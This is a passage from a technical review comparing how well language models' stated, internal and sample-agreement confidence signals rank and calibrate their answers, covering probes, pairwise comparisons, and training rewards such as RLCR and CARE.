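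| Signal | ECE | Murphy resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioral | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the shared questions, agreement has the worst calibration but twice the Murphy resolution of the verbal signal, which more than offsets its calibration error in the Brier score. Choosing a signal by ECE would mean picking the one that least separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

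The verbal signal's low ECE comes largely from recalibration. Ghosh and colleagues fitted each signal to marked answers separately for each combination of model and question set, which moves a signal that carries no information close to the accuracy on that set. In nine of the ten combinations behind the table, the recalibrated verbal confidence never went above 0.50.

This recalibration also adds information about the question sets to every signal. Suppose a model is right on 10% of one set and 46% of another set of the same size. If recalibration assigns every answer its set's accuracy as its confidence, the ECE is 0 and the Murphy resolution is 0.18² = 0.032, the same as the verbal signal's in the table, even though all the answers within a set are tied. In a sign of this effect, Ghosh and colleagues found that the correlation between the verbal and internal signals rose from 0.086 before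 recalibration to 0.83 after it, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty. The verbal signal may therefore contain even less information about individual answers than its resolution suggests, and the advantage of agreement within a set may be more than twofold.

The results also depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. Besides the five labels, they asked for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a choice between answering and passing. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but chose to pass on 26.8% of those questions. Under this scoring, passing is better only if the chance of being right is below two thirds, so a stated confidence of 90 or more and a pass cannot both reflect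 the same belief.

### More samples from reasoning models

Stated confidence does much better in some reasoning models. Del and colleagues tested three with up to eight samples per question, on 17 tasks. They took the most common answer and attached two signals to it: the share of samples that gave it, and the average confidence stated in those samples. They also tried the plain average of the two signals. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over tasks and models:

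| | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 | Agreement, 2 | Agreement, 8 | Both, 2 | Both, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 73.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 68.5 | 72.6 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

In every row, two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone. Ties explain much of this, because agreement between two samples is always 0.5 or 1. Suppose the two samples agree on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. Among pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer then has higher agreement in 36%, lower in 6% and equal in 58%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 65%. If stated confidence ranks the correct answer first in 70% of the tied pairs, the AUROC rises to 0.36 + 0.58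 × 0.7 = 77%. Averaging the two signals has almost the same effect as using stated confidence only to break ties, because stated confidences must differ by more than 0.5 to outweigh a difference in agreement.

Comparisons between columns with the same number of samples are the most reliable because the answers are identical. Taking more samples can change the most common answer, so part of the gain from two samples to eight may come from a change in which answers are wrong. The mathematics averages also depend heavily on 60 competition problems, which count as much as each of two sets with over 1,300 questions. Without them, agreement between two samples would score 64.7% instead of 70.6%.

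Del and colleagues also had each model reread its finished reasoning and rate it under three instructions, keeping the answers and reasoning the same. In mathematics, the AUROC was 73.8% with an instruction to check the steps, 70.4% with a plain request, and 67.6% with an instruction to look for words that express doubt.

### Asking which of two answers is more certain

A model that states the same confidence for most of its answers may still be able to compare them. GPT-4, for instance, stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions in an earlier test. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) showed models pairs of questions with the models' own answers and asked which question they were more confident they had answered correctly. When only one of the two answers is correct, choosing that question counts as a win in pairwise resolution.

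Comparing every pair would take too many requests, so they matched each question with up to 15 random others and turned the choices into scores with methods designed for games and tournaments. One of these is the Elo system from chess. Each question starts with 1,000 points. If question *i* has *s*ᵢ points and question *j* has *s*ⱼ, the expected probability that the model chooses *i* is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

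The winner gains 400 × (1 − *P*) points, where *P* is its expected probability of winning, and the loser loses the same number. If questions A and B both start at 1,000 and the model prefers A, A rises to 1,200 and B falls to 800. If A then beat a new question C, also starting at 1,000, it would gain only 96 points, because its expected probability of winning was already 76%. If B beat C instead, B would gain 304. The researchers also used the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the choices at once, and TrueSkill, which tracks how uncertain each score is.

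The study covered five models, all since superseded, and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Direct rating | Repeated ratings, combined | Comparisons with TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

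Comparisons beat direct ratings for every model. Llama's score rose from 0.575 to 0.856, the strongest case in these studies of a near-chance score that came from the question the model was asked. The model gave the better signal in words, so getting it didn't require reading internal activations or training a classifier on them.

Comparisons do less well against repeated ratings, a method that samples 15 answers, each with its own rating, and combines them. Repeated ratings have the higher AUROC for three of the five models and, without Llama, average 0.733 against 0.727 for comparisons. The two methods can also end up with different answers. Shrivastava and colleagues emphasize another measure, the model's accuracy averaged over all possible shares of answers kept, on which comparisons lead for four of the five models. But that measure depends on how many answers are right as well as on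 how confidence ranks them.

Some of the signal comes from question difficulty. When GPT-4o judged which of two questions was harder without seeing its answers, its result on that measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. Direct ratings, given along with the answers, reached 84%. The scores also can't be read as probabilities, and scoring a new question requires a set of other questions to compare it with.

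### What probes add to the stated number

Probes have usually ranked answers better than stated confidence, though not always. The table shows AUROCs from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* and from Sarfati and colleagues, who studied models that forecast news events:

| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B, trivia | 0.669 | 0.919 |
| Ministral-3-8B, hard factual questions | 0.531 | 0.628 |
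| Qwen3-14B, trivia | 0.825 | 0.948 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.758 | 0.756 |

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes score 0.09 to 0.15 higher in AUROC than stated confidence, which is within the range of these differences.

Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained specifically to forecast, is the exception. Its probe and its stated probability rank forecasts equally well, but the probe is better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

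For the GLM models, some of the probe's advantage may come from answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning, which Sarfati and colleagues included in the probe's input. After they removed the cases where this happened, GLM-4.5-Air's probe was still ahead by 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). GLM-4.7-Flash's probe was ahead by 0.055, but the interval (−0.006 to 0.111) includes zero, so its advantage in ranking is uncertain.

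The comparison also favors the probe, because it is trained on answers marked right or wrong. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained its trivia probes on 10,000 questions, and a probe can learn from these which topics the model tends to get wrong. The model has no such record when it states its confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same marked answers would not remove the probe's advantage, because an increasing rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged.

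Much of what probes detect seems to concern the question rather than the particular answer. Among answers to the same question, Qwen3-14B's probe had an AUROC of 0.650, only slightly above the 0.637 for agreement between samples. For Ministral-3-8B, agreement scored higher than the probe, with 0.669 compared to 0.637. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes could reach about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before Eternis-Forecaster began reasoning.

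Ghosh and colleagues trained their probe to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was correct. For factual questions, a classifier that saw only the words of the question usually predicted disagreement as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe became informative.

Still, the signal reflects more than question difficulty. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a classifier of the same design that used only text features did clearly worse than the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that included question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, the internal states added little to that baseline across questions, but they separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

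A probe can rank answers well on a new task even when its confidence values are poorly calibrated there. The trivia probe for Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.864 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.638 for the model's stated confidence on the same responses. But the probe's ECE was 0.398, because its scale came from trivia questions that the model got right 73% of the time, while the model got 94% of the mathematics problems right. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the ranking transferred well between two kinds of mathematics. A probe for Qwen3-8B, trained on one collection of problems, had an AUROC of 0.894 on competition problems, compared with 0.752 for the best signal without a probe.

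*Not One Belief* (2026) is less encouraging. It cites earlier work in which signals of truthfulness transferred poorly between datasets. In its own dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading changed with the answer the model kept. A probe trained on correctness may therefore partly track the model's commitment to an answer, as stated confidence does.

A probe is a separate program trained to find information in a model's activations, so even one that ranks answers well does not show that the model can put that information into words, or could learn to. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict a model's accuracy and another to predict the confidence it would state. The probes explained 55% and 85% of the variation, respectively, but relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. A model can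 therefore contain information about its accuracy while the confidence it states depends mostly on something else.

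## Experiments that change a model's confidence

The comparisons so far score signals that a model already provides. Researchers can also change the confidence, by rescaling it or by training the model, and then measure ranking and calibration again. The two often don't change together, so a lower ECE is not good evidence of a better ranking.

### Temperature scaling in practice

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compared ways of getting confidence from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten sets of factual questions. Two of the methods, Thermometer and DACA, use temperature scaling. Their temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, which lowers confidence on every question. At a temperature of 5, a single probability of 0.99 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.52. The model answered only about 36% of the questions correctly, so lower confidence was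 closer to its accuracy.

These are averages over the five sets that resemble the study's training questions:

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.39 | 64.8% |
| Stated confidence | 0.37 | 67.2% |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 59.5% |
| DACA | 0.10 | 67.7% |
| Agreement with 20 sampled answers | 0.16 | 73.6% |
| Trained on 1,000 marked questions | 0.15 | 73.4% |
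| Trained on agreement, then on 1,000 marked questions | 0.05 | 84.4% |

Thermometer has one of the lowest ECEs but ranks answers worst. As proved earlier, a single temperature cannot change the order of single probabilities, yet the AUROCs for Thermometer and DACA differ from token probability's. These rows are therefore not a strict before-and-after comparison of one score.

The last two rows come from training, which can change how confidence ranks the answers. Ni and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, from the question, how often the model would be right, without changing the model's answers. One version learned only from 1,000 marked questions. The other first learned to predict agreement between sampled answers on more than 560,000 questions, which requires no marking. The extra stage improved both ECE and AUROC. They suggest that with few marked answers, the first version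 learned little more than the model's average accuracy.

### Rewards with a Brier penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. A method called RLCR rewards correctness and subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.99 and an incorrect one gets −0.81. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*.

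The first term, *z*, gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. With the penalty alone, a model could get the maximum reward by always answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that putting too much weight on confidence rewards can lead to this behavior.

A model can earn much of the available reward by learning its average accuracy. Suppose it is right 70% of the time and always states 0.99. Its average penalty is 0.294. If it learns to state 0.70 every time, the penalty falls to 0.21, but its pairwise resolution is still 50%. Now suppose it could also distinguish two halves of its answers, one right 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. Stating those values would lower the penalty to 0.17 and raise pairwise resolution to 74%. About two thirds of the total reduction in the penalty comes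 from learning the average, which does not improve the ranking. For a model that is right 30% of the time, with halves that are right 50% and 10% of the time, that first step accounts for 92% of the reduction.

### Too few distinct confidence values

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that such training also suffers from the narrow range of confidence values that models state before it begins. Three small models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions.

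The researchers trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, on about 37,000 mathematics questions, with eight responses per question. During training with RLCR and two related methods, ECE fell from about 24–26% to 8–14% and the Brier score improved, but AUROC fell from 71–74% to 64–68%.

This fall in AUROC did not carry over to most of the test results. The next table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of other kinds, with all values in percent and the Brier score multiplied by 100:

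| Training | AUROC, math | ECE, math | Brier, math | AUROC, other | ECE, other | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 45.2 |
| Reward for correctness only | 73.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RLCR | 82.4 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 69.4 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.9 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 61.2 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 86.3 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 71.3 | 18.2 | 23.2 |

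RLCR improved both ranking and calibration on these benchmarks, as did three of the other four confidence rewards that Wang and colleagues tested. The fourth, C3RL, lowered AUROC in both groups. The training curves may look worse because the three methods discarded questions whose eight responses were all correct or all incorrect. Without these easiest and hardest questions, a model gains less from recognizing difficulty.

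Wang and colleagues' explanation for the limited gains is that training can reinforce only the values that the model actually states. They prove that the push toward a confidence value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where π*ᵢ* is the probability of stating value *i*, η*ᵢ* is the internal score that determines this probability, *uᵢ* is the average reward for stating the value, and *J* is the average reward over all values. Suppose a model states 0.95 on 99% of its attempts at a hard question and 0.30 on the rest, and 0.30 is its true chance of being right. The value 0.30 then appears at least once in only 8% of groups of eight responses. The push toward it is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated each value half the time. In the actual training runs, eight responses contained fewer than 5.3 distinct values on average.

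Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own responses to widen its range of confidence values. They sampled 50 responses per question and set each response's target confidence to the average of its own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of that question's responses that were correct. If 60% of the responses are correct, the target is 0.80 for a correct response and 0.30 for an incorrect one. They then selected 349 examples for each of 100 target values, so that the training data covered the whole scale evenly. They used every example to train the model's confidence, but only the correct responses to train its reasoning.

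Starting from the fine-tuned model improved average AUROC, ECE and Brier score for all five confidence rewards in both groups of benchmarks. It also roughly doubled the number of distinct values per question during training. For RLCR, the improvement held across three training runs.

Outside mathematics, fine-tuning on its own cut ECE from 46.9% to 25.5% but lowered AUROC from 65.7% to 61.2%. On DROP, a set of questions about written passages, a model trained with a reward called DCPO had an ECE of only 2.3% but an AUROC of 59%. Its Brier score was 0.133, barely better than the 0.138 it would have had by stating its average accuracy every time. Fine-tuning the model before DCPO training improved AUROC to 76% but worsened ECE to 13.6%.

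The number of distinct values is only part of the explanation, because fine-tuning also teaches the model which of its responses were wrong. When Wang and colleagues allowed only ten confidence levels, fine-tuning followed by RLCR still reached an AUROC of 84.1% in mathematics, compared with 81.8% for RLCR alone with 101 levels. In another test, they skipped the step that balances the target values. The fine-tuned model then mostly used about three values instead of about thirty, but its AUROC before reinforcement learning was 81.7%, slightly higher than the 79.9% it reached with balancing.

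A model's stated confidence can stay near its initial value despite training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports a less successful attempt, in which Qwen3-14B received a similar reward for 437 steps but its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. ECE moved between 0.12 and 0.22 only because accuracy changed, and AUROC showed no clear trend. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, so the result does not show that the reward cannot work.

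### Rewarding order across questions

Rodriguez and Rohrbach designed a reward that depends on how an answer's confidence compares with that of other answers. Their method, CARE, pools 384 responses to 12 mathematics questions. For each of seven tolerated error rates, from 0 to 25%, it finds the confidence threshold τ that accepts the most responses without exceeding that rate. A correct answer with confidence *c* earns (*c* − τ)² if *c* is above τ and loses that amount if *c* is below it. For an incorrect answer, the signs are reversed. Two further rewards encourage the model to state varied confidence values.

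The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Before computing ECE and the Brier score, they fitted an increasing correction to the confidence of each trained model:

| Training | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 46.5% | 12.3% | 0.209 |
| RLCR | 67.8% | 8.7% | 0.166 |
| CARE | 83.7% | 12.5% | 0.148 |

The first and last models have almost the same ECE, but their AUROCs differ by 37 points. RLCR has the best calibration but is much less useful for selecting answers. A user who tolerates a 5% error rate could accept 42.4% of the answers from CARE and only 0.8% from RLCR.

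The researchers also removed the threshold reward but kept the Brier penalty and the rewards for varied values. A user could then accept 16.3% of the answers at the 5% tolerance, so varied values helped somewhat. But the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible shares accepted, was 19.3%, the same as for RLCR, compared with 12.5% with the threshold reward. In this experiment, most of the improvement in overall ranking came from rewarding the order.

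### An agent that predicts its own failure

A model can also state its confidence about a task that is still under way. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Four versions of the training used a Brier reward that compared this confidence with the final outcome, plus a term that affected the spread of the confidence values. A control version received a reward for stating its confidence in the required format, but not for the accuracy of that confidence.

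| Measure | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success rate of the most confident 10% of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the fall in ECE comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Successful attempts accounted for 5.7% of steps, and average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. An agent that always stated a confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents' scores, but its confidence would not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

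Hathidara relies on AUROC and selective execution (acting only on the most confident steps). Both depend only on the order of the confidence values. Training with each of the four rewards raised early-step AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101 compared with the untrained agent. The control's gain of 0.019 could be due to chance.

The restriction to early steps matters because an agent can predict failure from the length of the attempt. Over all steps, a score based only on the step number had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, but it was no better than chance over the first three steps.

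Most of the gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. Among attempts at the same task, Hathidara found no clear improvement in ALFWorld, but only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures in the two versions being compared. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, early-step AUROC within tasks rose by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130). Each result comes from a single training run.

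The form of the reward mattered less in a test on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. Six confidence rewards, including one based only on order, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.56 without a confidence reward. The advantage of rewarding order in mathematics may therefore depend on the task or on the details of CARE.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

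Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option. They trained a copy of the model, with a probe attached, to predict this value before answering. The original model still supplied the answers, so training changed the confidence without changing the errors.

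Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the predictions reached a correlation of 0.73 on topics not used in training. Part of this difference may come from using a probe instead of a stated number.

The researchers also compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favors one option, whether or not it is correct. For *M* options,

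$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities. If a model gives 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy on the question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

Across all the tests, the trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data and moved closer to consistency the more a question differed from that data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the held-out topics were less similar, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following consistency on the science and medical tests.

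This kind of training may therefore miss errors that a model makes consistently. On four-option medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, even though it almost always chose the same wrong option on many of them. Sampling more answers would not expose these errors, because the samples would agree.

Consistency can still give a useful ranking. Suppose a model gives 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, and that 600 of the correct ones and 100 of the incorrect ones are highly consistent. Confidence of 0.86 for the consistent answers and 0.33 for the others would be calibrated, with a pairwise resolution of 76%. But any confidence threshold that removed the 100 consistent errors would also remove the 600 consistent correct answers. If the model gave 600 consistent correct answers and 300 consistent errors on a new subject, only 67% of its consistent answers would be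 right, and a confidence of 0.86 would be too high.

Marked answers can help when they come from similar questions. Ni and colleagues found that agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 55% on one set of Wikipedia questions that require several steps. Their method, which also used 1,000 marked questions from several sets including this one, reached 82%. Agreement seems to be more reliable on questions less like the training data. On MMLU, which has a different question format, a version trained only on 560,000 marked questions ranked answers less well than one that first learned to predict agreement.

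### What caused the changes

A controlled experiment can show that a reward changed the ranking, but the comparison is cleanest when the answers stay the same. Ni and colleagues and Yax and colleagues trained only the confidence, so all methods were compared on the same errors. Reinforcement learning also changes the answers, and therefore the pairs used to compute AUROC. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone raised average accuracy in mathematics from 59.3% to 64.2%, but raised AUROC only from 71.9% to 73.2%. RLCR reached a similar accuracy, 65.3%, and an AUROC of 82.4%. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not explain RLCR's gain in AUROC, although the two trained models may have made different errors.

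The fine-tuning by Wang and colleagues added new confidence values and information about errors at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one caused the improvement. A fuller test would start reinforcement learning from two models trained on the same marked answers but with different numbers of confidence values.

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and the effects may change with size. In Ni and colleagues' study, learning to predict agreement before training on 1,000 marked questions raised AUROC by 11 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 9 for the 14-billion model, and 5 for the 32-billion model. The larger models started with better rankings, so they had less room to improve.

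The tasks were also narrow, mainly mathematics, short factual questions and simulated environments, where a program or another model can mark each result. Even among these, ranking often improved less on tasks the model was not trained on. RLCR training on mathematics raised AUROC by 10.5 points on mathematics benchmarks but by 3.7 on the others.
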